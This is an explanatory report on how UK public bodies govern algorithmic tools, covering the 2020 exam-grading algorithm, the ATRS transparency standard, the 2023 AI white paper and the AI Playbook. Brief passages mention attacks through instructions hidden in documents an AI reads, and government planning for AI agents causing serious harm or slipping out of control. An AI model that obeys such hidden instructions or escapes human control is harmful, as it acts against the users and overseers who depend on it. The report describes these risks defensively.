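# UK Government Principles and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for Algorithmic Tools in Public Services

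## Algorithms in public services and the 2020 exam grades controversy

Public bodies in the United Kingdom use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which visa applications get a closer look, which tenants may be falling behind with the rent, and what goes into the notes of a social worker's visit. Since 2021 the government has had a standard form for telling the public about such software, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Each completed form, called an ATRS record, describes one tool and is published on the government's website, GOV.UK. There are also general principles for the use of AI, guidance for officials, and older laws on data protection and equality. Whether a body has to follow any of these depends on what sort of body it is and who made the rule.

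### Tools that decide, sort and talk

An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into an output. The government's instructions to departments, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, define an algorithmic tool as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to support or solve a specific problem. The definition covers both AI and ordinary statistical models, though the word "complex" is open to interpretation. Joy Aston and Mark Durkee worked at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one of the two government teams that developed the standard. Writing for the statistics regulator, they explain that the public understood "algorithmic tool" more readily than "statistical model". The term also draws attention to how front-line staff use a model.

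Some tools make decisions without an official's involvement. For example, a council's website could check an application for a travel pass against other records, then issue or refuse the pass automatically. Other tools score people or sort cases and leave the decision to an official. The government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the example of a machine learning system (one that works out its rules from past data) whose score helps a department determine whether somebody is eligible for benefits. Tools can also interact directly with the public, as in the guidance's example of a chatbot on a council website that answers residents' queries and points them to the right page.

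Software that only scores cases can in effect decide them if officials follow the score every time, as an official with two minutes per case may do. The law treats decisions differently depending on how much a human was involved, so how the official actually uses the score can make a significant legal difference.

### How an algorithm graded a year of pupils

In March 2020 ministers closed schools in England and cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid-19. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, to have grades awarded without exams and to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked schools for the grade that teachers thought each pupil would have got in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. Universities select applicants on their A levels, the exams that English pupils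 sit at 18. For most A-level classes, Ofqual's algorithm disregarded the teachers' grades and used the ranking.

It started from the school's record in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted that record for the ability of the new class. For any one grade, the share of pupils who would get it was roughly

C + r(q − p)

where C is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade. National data linked pupils' earlier exam results to their later A-level grades, and from those data Ofqual predicted a share for this year's class (q) and for the school's past classes (p). The last term, r, is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Take a school where 5 per cent of chemistry pupils had got an A*, the top grade. If the national data predicted 12 per cent for the new class and 9 per cent for its predecessors, and Ofqual could match every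 pupil, the school's share of A* grades rose to 8 per cent. The algorithm then worked down the teachers' ranking, giving out the top grade until the share ran out, then the next grade, and so on to the bottom. A last step set national boundaries so that the country's results as a whole stayed near those of earlier years.

The grading algorithm was a fairly simple statistical calculation that used no machine learning. It held national results steady, as the minister had asked, but caused problems for individual pupils. An outstanding pupil at a school with no recent A* grades had little chance of getting one, whatever the teachers thought, because the school's past results left almost no A* grades to award. At the bottom of the ranking, a pupil was likely to fail a subject in 2020 if someone at the school had usually failed it in previous years.

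Results from a few past pupils are a poor basis for predicting how the next few will do, so Ofqual let teachers' grades stand in the smallest classes, of about five or fewer, and gave them partial weight in classes of up to about fifteen. This tended to favour private schools, because teachers' grades were generous on average and small classes are more common in those schools.

Pupils in England got their results on 13 August. About 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives. An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *Designing transparency for government AI*, describes this as an unfair benefit to private school pupils and a limit on the results of publicly funded schools. That is right about the outcome, though the formula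 did not include the type of school and the advantage arose from class size.

The same thing had happened in Scotland about a week earlier. Its exam authority, using a different model, lowered about 125,000 grades on 4 August, and the Scottish government restored them on 11 August. In England, pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and many lost university places. On 17 August, Ofqual and Williamson abandoned the calculated grades and let each pupil keep the teachers' grade, or the calculated one where that was higher. Wales and Northern Ireland changed course on the same day. As a result, about 38 per cent of A-level grades in England were A or above, up from about 25 per cent the year before. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the controversy.

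### What secrecy added

Ofqual consulted the public on its general approach in the spring, and people who followed education policy knew that schools' past results would count, but outsiders did not have the details. The Commons Education Committee asked in July for the model to be published immediately. Ofqual did not publish the full technical account until results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two of its experts in April. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the society refused terms that would have stopped them from commenting for years. The rules also forbade teachers to tell pupils their rank, and pupils had no individual right to appeal against it once results were out.

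If independent statisticians had had the formula in May, they would very probably have spotted the small-class problem, since it follows from the rules without any data. *Designing transparency for government AI* makes a similar argument about several such controversies, including Robodebt, an Australian scheme that generated false debts for people on benefits. It argues that opacity made the damage worse and that earlier disclosure would have let developers and the public find some of the risks before the tools went live.

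Earlier disclosure may not have changed the outcome. The instruction to keep grades in line with earlier years was public from the start, and it made it almost certain that many pupils would get lower grades than their teachers had submitted. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, reviewed the exam models of all four UK nations. It pointed out in 2021 that different models had ended in the same failure, and it thought the task itself was a large part of the difficulty. Disclosure would have started the argument while ministers could still have chosen another approach, but it would not have guaranteed that they did.

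### From the exam grades to a demand for disclosure

The Office for Statistics Regulation's review made transparency central to public confidence in such models, and Aston and Durkee name the exam grades as perhaps the most prominent example of why that confidence was needed. The case added to existing calls for transparency. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had been studying bias in algorithms since before the pandemic. Its November 2020 report recommended a mandatory duty of transparency for public bodies that use algorithms to support significant decisions about individuals, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *Government publishes public sector algorithmic transparency standard*. In August 2020, the same month as the exam results, the Home Office dropped a tool for sorting visa applications while facing a legal challenge. The Central Digital and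 Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) lists the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute among those who had called for more openness.

The government made commitments in its data strategy of September 2020 and its AI strategy of September 2021. These led to a standard for public bodies, which Lord Agnew (2021) announced to Parliament that November in *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency*. The standard was voluntary, although the advisory body had asked for an obligation.

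### Who can give orders to whom

Ministers run departments, such as the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions, and answer to Parliament for them. Each department also has arm's-length bodies, which are linked to it but run separately. Some are much closer to their department than others. A list that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport gave to a Commons committee shows that the British Library answers to the department, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, answers directly to Parliament (DCMS, 2026). Regulators need some independence from ministers because they police government as well as business, but ministers can still direct them where an Act allows it. Williamson's instruction to Ofqual, for example, rested on a 2009 Act that allows the education secretary to tell the regulator which government policies to take into account.

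Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments and legislatures, which control schools, health and local government, so the UK had four exam algorithms in 2020. Westminster, however, makes data protection law for the whole UK.

No single UK regulator is responsible for AI as a whole. The Information Commission (until recently the Information Commissioner's Office) enforces data protection law, the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law, and other regulators cover their own sectors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body co-ordinates their work.

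A council is a separate legal body set up under an Act of Parliament, with its own budget and elected councillors who answer to local voters. Council staff do not work for ministers, as departmental officials do, so a minister can make a council act only by using a power granted by Parliament or by attaching conditions to funding. Central government's decision that its own organisations must publish ATRS records therefore applies only within central government. For the rest of the public sector, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* says only that the standard is "recommended".

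Since 2015, the UK government has required councils in England by regulation to publish every item of spending over £500, but it has not introduced an equivalent requirement for algorithms.

### Policy, guidance and statute

Statute means Acts of Parliament and the regulations ministers make under them. It binds whoever it names, and courts enforce it. Policy is a government's decision about how it will behave. Ministers can change it quickly, and the pressure to comply comes mostly from senior officials, the Treasury's control of money and questions in Parliament, though courts sometimes hold a public body to its own published policy if it departs from it without good reason. Guidance is advice on how to do something well. A public body can usually ignore it without breaking any rule, unless a statute requires the body to take it into account.

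*Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* is filed under "Guidance" on GOV.UK, but it says that departments "must publish" a record or show how they plan to. The requirement comes from a policy commitment, and there is no ATRS Act under which a member of the public could go to court. The Cabinet Office defended this arrangement in an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, arguing that the standard was still maturing and that putting it into law too early might make it harder to keep up with the technology. It also conceded that the government had no comprehensive view of the automated decision-making tools in use.

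The Freedom of Information Act 2000 provides a statutory route to information from councils and departments alike. Anyone may write to a public authority and ask for information it holds. (Scottish public bodies come under a similar Act of the Scottish Parliament.) The authority normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse on listed grounds, such as that disclosure would help criminals or harm a supplier's commercial interests, but for many of these it must first weigh the public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse if finding the material would cost too much. Regulations made in 2004 set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies. A requester who is refused can ask the authority to look again, then complain to the Information Commission, and then go to a tribunal.

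The system works only if somebody knows what to ask for. A resident who does not know that the council scores tenants will not request the scoring rules. An ATRS record is meant to remove that obstacle, since the public body publishes it without being asked.

### Where responsibility lies now

Several teams have run the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in five years. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, a Cabinet Office unit founded in January 2021. The Centre moved into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023 and was renamed the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit in early 2024. The unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced an updated template and a new online repository for the records, again jointly with the Central Digital and Data Office. Both teams then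 joined an enlarged Government Digital Service, according to its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The service, by then part of DSIT, was still in charge in February 2026. When an MP asked that month whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to the service's work on the ATRS. The service's page *Working in the open* lists an Algorithmic Transparency Team as the contact.

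On 22 July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Government Digital Service moves to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute go to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce reports to the centre of government. The Public Sector Fraud Authority goes to the Department for Work and Pensions.

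The fact sheet does not mention the ATRS, but the standard probably moved to DCMS too, since the team that runs it belongs to the Government Digital Service. Later documents are consistent with this. DCMS's September structure chart includes the service's digital transformation group, with the Government Chief AI Officer and the Government Chief Data Officer. In October a DCMS minister answered for the government's public data portal (Spencer and Peacock, 2026, in *Research*). If so, one department asks public bodies to disclose their tools while another urges the civil service to adopt more of them, although the Chief AI Officer is in the department that asks for disclosure.

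DCMS also took over sponsorship of the Information Commission, which handles complaints about refused information requests and misused personal data. The former Information Commissioner resigned when an investigation upheld multiple allegations about his conduct, and a new board then took over at the end of September. On 26 November the culture secretary, Nandy, appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to examine how the Commission is run, including its relationship with DCMS (*Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*, 2026).

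## The 2023 white paper: five principles applied by existing regulators

The ATRS was sixteen months old when the government published a general policy on regulating AI. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament. In a white paper, ministers set out their plans and ask for comments, usually before they introduce a bill. Donelan did not plan a bill at first, arguing that legislating too early would put undue burdens on businesses. She wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles instead.

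Businesses were the white paper's main audience, and the government illustrated its plans with a fictional insurance company and a fictional recruitment agency. But the policy covered every sector, and several of the regulators it relied on also oversee councils and government departments.

### AI as adaptive and autonomous

The UK government described AI by two characteristics that, in its view, make ordinary rules hard to apply, adaptivity and autonomy, and chose not to write a legal definition. AI systems are adaptive because developers train them on data, once or continually, and they infer patterns that people often cannot easily see. They may also make kinds of inference that their programmers did not foresee, so it can be hard to explain why they produced a particular result. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a person's express intention or continuing control,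 which makes it hard to settle who is responsible.

One of the government's examples was medical triage software. It is adaptive because it learns from health records to predict patients' conditions, and autonomous because it recommends treatment, sometimes directly to the patient. If wrong advice harms a patient, it is unclear who is liable.

The white paper's loose definition of AI was adequate because no legal duty depended on it and regulators could tailor it to their sectors. But it excludes much of the software that public bodies use. Ofqual's grading formula was hardly adaptive, and anyone with the formula and the data could work out why a pupil had received a B. A council spreadsheet that gives tenants points for missed payments probably falls outside the definition too, even if the points determine who gets a warning letter. The ATRS uses the wider term "algorithmic tool", so it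 can cover software that the white paper does not.

### The five principles

The principles build on an earlier set from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They describe how AI should work, but the government addressed them to regulators, which were to turn them into guidance for the organisations they oversee. A council or department would therefore mostly encounter the principles through that guidance. The white paper is still detailed enough to show what each principle would involve for a public body.

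The first principle is safety, security and robustness. An AI system should work reliably and as intended throughout its use, and the people in charge of it should keep looking for risks. The UK government thought regulators might require regular testing and security checks. A council using a model to predict rent arrears would need to test it before launch and again later, since a change in benefit rules can make last year's payments a poor guide to this year's. The council would also have to control who could see the data.

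Under the principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability", transparency means telling the relevant people about a system, for instance how, when and for what purpose an organisation uses it. Explainability is how far those people can understand the way the system reaches its decisions. An annex to the white paper lists the information that regulators should expect organisations to provide: the system's nature and purpose, the data behind it, its logic, and who is accountable for it. An ATRS record contains much of the same information.

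The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. The white paper says the amount of information should match the risk, but people directly affected by a system should be able to get enough to enforce their rights. If a council refused someone a payment, that would presumably include the fact that software scored the claim and the main reasons for the score. The government accepted that developers cannot always explain an AI system's logic in terms people understand, but thought this posed no substantial risk in many settings.

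The fairness principle draws most directly on existing law. AI should not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate unfairly, and an organisation should be able to justify decisions that seriously affect someone. For public bodies, the government cited the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. It also cited data protection law on solely automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement. A department that scores benefit claims should therefore know whether its scores disadvantage disabled people, for example, and be able to justify any difference.

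The government acknowledged that the principles can conflict. For example, a council cannot easily check whether its tool treats ethnic groups alike unless it holds data on ethnicity, which the law classes as especially sensitive. Regulators were to decide which principle should come first in such cases.

Under the accountability and governance principle, an organisation should have clear lines of responsibility for a system from design to retirement, record key decisions, assess the likely impact and allow audits where appropriate. For a council, this suggests a named official who is responsible for the tool and a contract that lets the council see how the supplier built and tested it. The white paper did not settle how legal responsibility should be divided between the company that develops a model, the one that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product, because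 the government thought it was too soon to decide.

The last principle, contestability and redress, is the weakest of the five. People should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm, but only "where appropriate". Regulators were to explain existing complaint routes and encourage organisations to make them easy to use. The government said it would not create new rights or routes to redress at this stage. This principle alone would not have given pupils in 2020 the individual right they lacked to appeal against their teachers' ranking.

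### Existing regulators, with help from the centre

The government wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than label a whole technology or sector as risky. For example, software that spots surface scratches on machinery is fairly low-risk, even in critical infrastructure such as a power station. A chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. The government also wanted regulators to consider the opportunities lost by not using AI, such as a chance to improve someone's health care.

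Existing regulators would judge each use of AI within their existing powers. Ministers thought a new AI regulator would cause confusion and conflict with the expert bodies already in place. Regulators could publish guidance, separately or together, and build the principles into their inspections and investigations. They could also decide that a principle did not matter much in their sector. Some had already told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles.

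To meet that concern, the government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time. Regulators would have to consider the principles and be able to show that they had done so, but the duty would not dictate the result. A regulator could consider the fairness principle, conclude that its sector needed no action, and still comply. Ministers would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked.

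A central government team would do the work that no single regulator could, which included keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, watching for new ones, looking for gaps and contradictions between regulators, and evaluating the framework as a whole. The government promised to issue the principles and initial guidance to regulators within six months, and its first evaluation would come at least a year after the white paper. The government also reported that many regulators had too few staff who understood AI.

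This design does not deal with cases where a regulator itself runs the algorithm, as Ofqual did in 2020. Relying on the sector's regulator in that case would have meant relying on the body that had made the mistake. The central team could have offered advice but would have had no power to intervene, because the government had promised to respect regulators' independence.

### The case for a list of high-risk uses

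The white paper dismissed the idea of a wide-ranging AI Act like the one the European Union was already drafting, according to the law firm Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The EU passed its Act in 2024. It bans a few practices outright and lists other uses as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use these systems also have duties, and all of these duties take effect in stages.

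A list tells an official which rules apply before the council signs a contract. The rules bind whether or not a regulator takes an interest, and a resident or a journalist can look them up. Under the British design, nobody has to decide in advance that scoring benefit claims deserves more care than answering questions about bin collections, except where some other law requires it. (Data protection law does something of the kind, since it demands a written assessment before high-risk uses of personal data.)

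The main argument against a list is that legislators have to guess what will matter. The first draft of the EU Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. A list can also catch harmless software that falls under one of its headings. The EU tried to avoid this by exempting some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, so suppliers still have to judge the particular use, as they would in Britain.

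The case for a list of uses looks stronger for public services than for commerce. The decisions that matter most are fairly few and change slowly: who gets a benefit, a visa or a home, and which families social services visit. The technology behind these decisions changes much faster, but the list does not need to mention it. Residents who dislike their council's software also cannot change councils as easily as customers can change insurers.

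### One council, several overseers

Suppose an English council buys software that ranks reports of children at risk, so that social workers see the most urgent first. The Information Commission can examine whether the council handles the families' data lawfully and fairly, and can order changes. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can ask whether the council considered the software's effect on ethnic minority or disabled families, as the public sector equality duty requires.

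A parent who thinks the council acted wrongly can complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which looks for fault in how the council acted and recommends a remedy. Ofsted, which inspects children's services, may notice that urgent cases are waiting too long. If the council used a similar tool on its own tenants, the Regulator of Social Housing and the Housing Ombudsman would largely replace Ofsted and the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman.

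Each of these bodies would consider the software within its own remit, but none is specifically responsible for checking whether the ranking is accurate, and the council does not normally have to tell any of them before it starts using the software. The ombudsman depends on complaints, which, like freedom of information requests, come only from people who know there is something to ask about. An inspector could see the effects of a bad tool without learning that the tool caused them.

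In the white paper, the UK government relied mainly on joint guidance to coordinate regulators. For its hypothetical recruitment agency, it expected the data protection, equality and employment regulators to explain in one document what information to provide, how to look for bias and how a rejected candidate could object. A council would also benefit from joint guidance, perhaps more than a recruitment agency, because it runs so many different services.

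### What local government asked for

Three local government bodies answered the consultation together. The Local Government Association represents English councils, Socitm is a network of more than 2,500 digital managers, and Solace is the professional body for council chief executives and senior managers. In their reply, the Local Government Association's *AI*, they agreed with ministers that regulation had to be balanced with innovation. Much of the reply was about whether councils could cope.

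The staff who check that councils handle data lawfully were skilled but overstretched. Some suppliers aimed their sales at service managers who did not know enough to judge the product, and it was not always clear how a product used AI. The three bodies wanted AI to assist decision-makers rather than replace them, especially in social services. They also warned that councils could fall behind if they could not afford the technology.

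The Local Government Association and its partners' most ambitious request was for common AI standards for the whole public sector. These would rest on a statement of principles shared by central and local government and based on the Nolan principles, the seven standards of conduct for people in public office. They also asked for money for training, a list of vetted suppliers for high-risk work such as social care, and a formal role for local government in national AI policy.

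The Information Commissioner's Office looked into councils' use of algorithms in welfare and social care. It found no evidence that the tools had harmed claimants or cost them money, and found that people were meaningfully involved before final decisions. The inquiry covered how councils handled data in particular services, so it is weak evidence about housing or about tools that councils have bought since. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was working with around 30 councils on how they applied the equality duty to AI.

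The reply also includes an example of why a technology's use matters more than the technology itself. One council objected to what it understood as an EU ban on facial recognition, because it used facial recognition and sentiment tracking at a suicide hotspot. The system allowed the council to act quickly to save lives, and the council did not store the data. The final EU Act's ban is narrower than the council feared, since the part on live identification in public places applies to law enforcement and has exceptions.

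The government published its conclusions in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The joint reply is not on its list of respondents, though that may only be because the list covers replies sent through the online survey. Some of the three bodies' requests appeared in another form. Instead of a list of vetted suppliers, the government planned AI Management Essentials, a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI, and would consult on making it compulsory for public contracts. Councils got less on the other points. A new steering committee was for government and regulators, and a £10 million fund for AI skills and tools was for regulators.

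### The response of February 2024

Officials counted 359 written replies to the white paper after removing duplicates and blanks. Only 14 came from the public sector, compared with 75 from AI and technology and 31 from arts and entertainment, where many worried about copyright. More than half of those who answered the question about the five principles thought they would cover the risks if regulators applied them effectively. Some doubted that anyone could enforce the principles without a law.

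More than half of respondents said that the existing ways to seek redress for harm from AI were inadequate, because people often do not know that an organisation has used AI and because going to court is expensive. Some wanted an AI ombudsman, an idea that also had strong support at meetings with small businesses and civil society groups. The UK government answered that regulators were already applying the redress principle within their existing remits, and that it was still studying who should be liable. It did not adopt the ombudsman proposal. It also did not adopt the risk categories that some respondents had suggested for uses such as law enforcement, which would have brought the policy a little closer to the EU's.

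Ministers also put off the legal duty on regulators, although most respondents favoured it. They argued that a voluntary approach offered "critical adaptability" while the system was new. Nearly a quarter of respondents had said that regulators would need more money and expertise to carry out the duty properly, and some feared that rushing it would do damage. These are reasonable grounds for delay, but the government set no date for a decision.

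Guidance for regulators came out on the same day, four or five months later than the white paper had promised. The UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) describes the principles as voluntary and leaves regulators to decide how to consider them. It adds that parts of the guidance might not apply to a regulator that treats all technologies alike.

In its *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach*, the UK government asked the main digital regulators and those responsible for health care, finance, education and human rights to publish their approaches to AI by 30 April 2024. Each regulator was to cover the risks in its sector, its current expertise and its plans for the next year. The government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* collects the responses. Publication lets outsiders compare the regulators, but the letters were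 only requests, and regulators faced no penalty for a thin plan.

The UK government illustrated the problem of liability with an imaginary accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's AI model. The model had learned from biased employment records, so the tool discriminates against a well-qualified candidate. Equality law will often hold only the accountancy firm liable, even though the firm knows least about how the model works. A council that buys a scoring tool is in much the same position.

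The government was more willing to consider binding rules for the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It admitted that regulating AI by where people use it could miss dangers in a model that thousands of organisations use for different purposes. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, but would not introduce its own until it understood the risks better.

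The most important announcement for public bodies was that the government would now require every department to use the ATRS. It would phase in the requirement during 2024 and planned to extend it to the rest of the public sector "over time". However, the requirement does not really fit the white paper's design, because it comes from central government and does not depend on any regulator to apply it.

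In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells found very little change from the original proposals and a good deal of self-congratulation. That is a fair judgement of the regulatory system, which was still mostly a set of plans. The ATRS decision was a real change for departments, but the standard remained voluntary for councils.

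### How things stand in late 2026

The UK has no general AI Act. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed one in a private member's bill that would have written the five principles into law and created an AI Authority. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He introduced a second version in March 2025 without government backing. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised narrower binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister set out the government's latest plans but announced neither a general AI bill nor one containing the narrower rules (Narayan, 2026).

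Existing regulators still apply existing law to AI, as the 2023 white paper set out. Departments must still publish ATRS records, and this requirement has become the policy's most concrete result for public services. Regulators can still use the five principles, but officials who build or buy AI now have a separate set of ten in the government's 2025 AI Playbook.

The plans to strengthen the system have been less successful. Regulators never got the planned legal duty to consider the principles. Central co-ordination does not seem to have lasted either, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body does this work. The July 2026 reorganisation abolished DSIT, the department that had been responsible for it. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that an urgent question in the Lords had put the new government under pressure to clarify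 its strategy and funding for AI and science.

The October statement is mainly about the dangers of powerful AI systems. Narayan reported that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and the government was urgently extending this work. It was also planning how to respond when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) cause serious harm. In the longer term, it would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help check AI developers' claims about their systems.

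The only bill in the statement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. It is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan was considering changes to deal with AI attacks and loss of control over AI systems, possibly including a way to report near misses. The white paper had also suggested learning from near misses, as part of the central work on risk.

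Lord Vallance chairs the new AI Taskforce, which leads the wider programme. The white paper cited his 2023 review of digital regulation to support its case against regulating too early. Since then, ministers' attention has moved from the uses of AI to the most capable models. Narayan mentioned better public services as one of the taskforce's aims, but did not mention the five principles or the ATRS.

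## The AI Playbook and its adaptation for councils

The government wrote the white paper's five principles for regulators. The AI Playbook, which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, launched on 10 February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials (Government Digital Service, *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, 2025). The UK Government (2025) expanded the playbook from an earlier guide to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and describes the ten principles as building on the white paper's five.

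The Playbook is for departments and "public sector organisations", which includes councils, but it was written mostly with the civil service in mind. The contributors it lists include GCHQ, the Met Office and Microsoft, but no councils. The free courses it recommends are on the civil service's training site.

### What the ten principles ask of officials

Officials should know what AI is and what its limits are (principle 1) and choose the right tool for the job (principle 6), which may not be AI. The Playbook states that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", which no longer describes the leading models. But its practical warning still holds, and officials should test a tool's accuracy and treat its output about a person as a "statistically informed guess". For example, a score that marks a tenant as likely to miss the rent is a guess, even if it appears on screen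 next to the tenant's actual payments.

One of the Playbook's case studies shows why testing matters. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's web pages, and invited 1,000 people to try it. About 69 per cent found it useful, but only 80 per cent of its answers were accurate, and some contained made-up information. The team concluded that it needed to be more accurate before a general launch. Asking users if they were satisfied would not have been enough, since people may well be satisfied with a wrong answer that is written confidently.

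Principles 2 and 3 cover lawful, ethical and secure use. Officials should get legal and data protection advice early, look for bias at every stage and talk to the people most likely to be harmed if the tool goes wrong. Before using personal data in an AI system, they need to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written account of the risks to people and how the organisation will reduce them. They must also guard against attacks specific to AI, such as instructions hidden in a document that the model will read. Staff must not type official information into a public chatbot unless that information is already public or cleared for publication.

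Under principle 4, a person should validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. Chatbots reply too quickly for that, so officials should control them through testing, regular checks and a way for users to report problems. The Playbook is inconsistent about full automation. One chapter lists it as a use to avoid, but then advises officials only to "be cautious" where the decision is significant. Under another, AI may only support a human decision-maker if a service affects someone's legal rights. That passage relies on data protection law as it stood in February 2025, and Parliament has since relaxed the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

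The Playbook also says human involvement should be "meaningful". How much involvement a case needs depends on the complexity of the output, its possible impact and the expertise required. The Playbook sets no minimum, so it does not settle whether an official with two minutes per case is really in control.

Principle 5 covers managing a tool from purchase to retirement. A model can become unreliable as conditions diverge from its training data, which is known as drift. Officials should watch for this, test every update and be able to return to an earlier version. They also need the right skills (principle 9) and proper assurance within their own organisation (principle 10), which in practice means a senior official who answers for the tool, a board that reviews AI projects and an inventory of every AI system in use. This inventory is for staff and auditors and is separate from the public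 ATRS record.

Under principle 7, on openness, officials should work with other teams and outside groups, tell the public where AI is used, and label automated replies. The Playbook repeats the ATRS requirement for central government. It encourages other public bodies to publish records too, although they do not have to comply "yet".

Finally, officials should involve their commercial colleagues from the start (principle 8). A public body cannot explain a tool if its supplier refuses to describe it, so the Playbook suggests contracts that require suppliers to provide the information an ATRS record needs. It also says that responsibility for a decision that AI makes or supports "always rests with the public organisation", a question the white paper left open. This statement would not bind a court, but it makes it harder for a department to blame its supplier.

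The buying chapter was soon out of date because it described the Procurement Act 2023 as not yet in force, and the Act took effect two weeks after publication. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* gave April 2026 as the due date for an update to the chapter.

### The Data and AI Ethics Framework

The team that runs the Playbook and the ATRS also maintains the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025). The framework dates from 2016, and the team revised it in December 2025 after hearing from more than 100 users across government, according to Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). The team added privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability to the older principles of transparency, accountability and fairness.

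The Playbook is mostly about how to run an AI project. The framework deals with whether a use of data is fair and justified, and comes with a self-assessment tool in which a team records its answers and revisits them as the project changes. The framework also covers more kinds of software, because it applies to any project that uses data, including ordinary algorithmic tools. The Playbook uses the OECD's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Like the white paper's definition, this probably excludes simple points systems.

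The framework goes further on disclosure than the ATRS requires. It recommends a record even for tools outside the standard's scope, and describes publishing data protection and equality impact assessments as good practice. Residents could learn a good deal about a tool from these assessments, which councils often have to write anyway.

The table below matches the two documents to the white paper. The match is approximate because several of the Playbook's principles serve more than one purpose.

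| White paper | AI Playbook | Data and AI Ethics Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Limits (1), security (3), life cycle (5) | Safety |
| Transparency and explainability | Openness (7) | Transparency |
| Fairness | Lawful and ethical use (2) | Fairness, privacy |
| Accountability and governance | Human control (4), assurance (10) | Accountability |
| Contestability and redress | No separate principle | Part of accountability |
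| No direct equivalent | Right tool (6), buying (8), skills (9) | Societal impact, environmental sustainability |

The main gap in the Playbook's ten principles is contestability and redress, since none of them is about a person's ability to challenge a decision. The chapter on ethics does cover this, in stronger terms than the white paper. Officials "must" tell people that AI is in use and give them a clear way to contest the result. But an official who reads only the ten headings, or the government's posters of them, would miss these requirements.

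### Who checks, and what happens if nobody follows them

Neither document is law, and neither sets a penalty. The Playbook often uses "must", but the word's force varies. Some instructions restate a legal duty, such as the duty to assess high-risk uses of personal data, which the Information Commission can enforce. Others repeat a policy that central government has set for itself, such as the ATRS requirement. Still others have no such basis. For example, officials must ensure that an AI system has a net positive effect on society, but it is unclear who could find them in breach.

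The strongest check is a spending control, which requires departments to put digital spending through an assurance process if it is above £100,000 for a public-facing service or £1 million for any other. A cheap tool or a supplier's free trial can stay below those limits however sensitive its use. Otherwise, an organisation's own boards and senior officials do most of the checking. The government has been firmer with its separate Digital, Data and Technology Playbook, expecting departments to follow it or explain why they have not.

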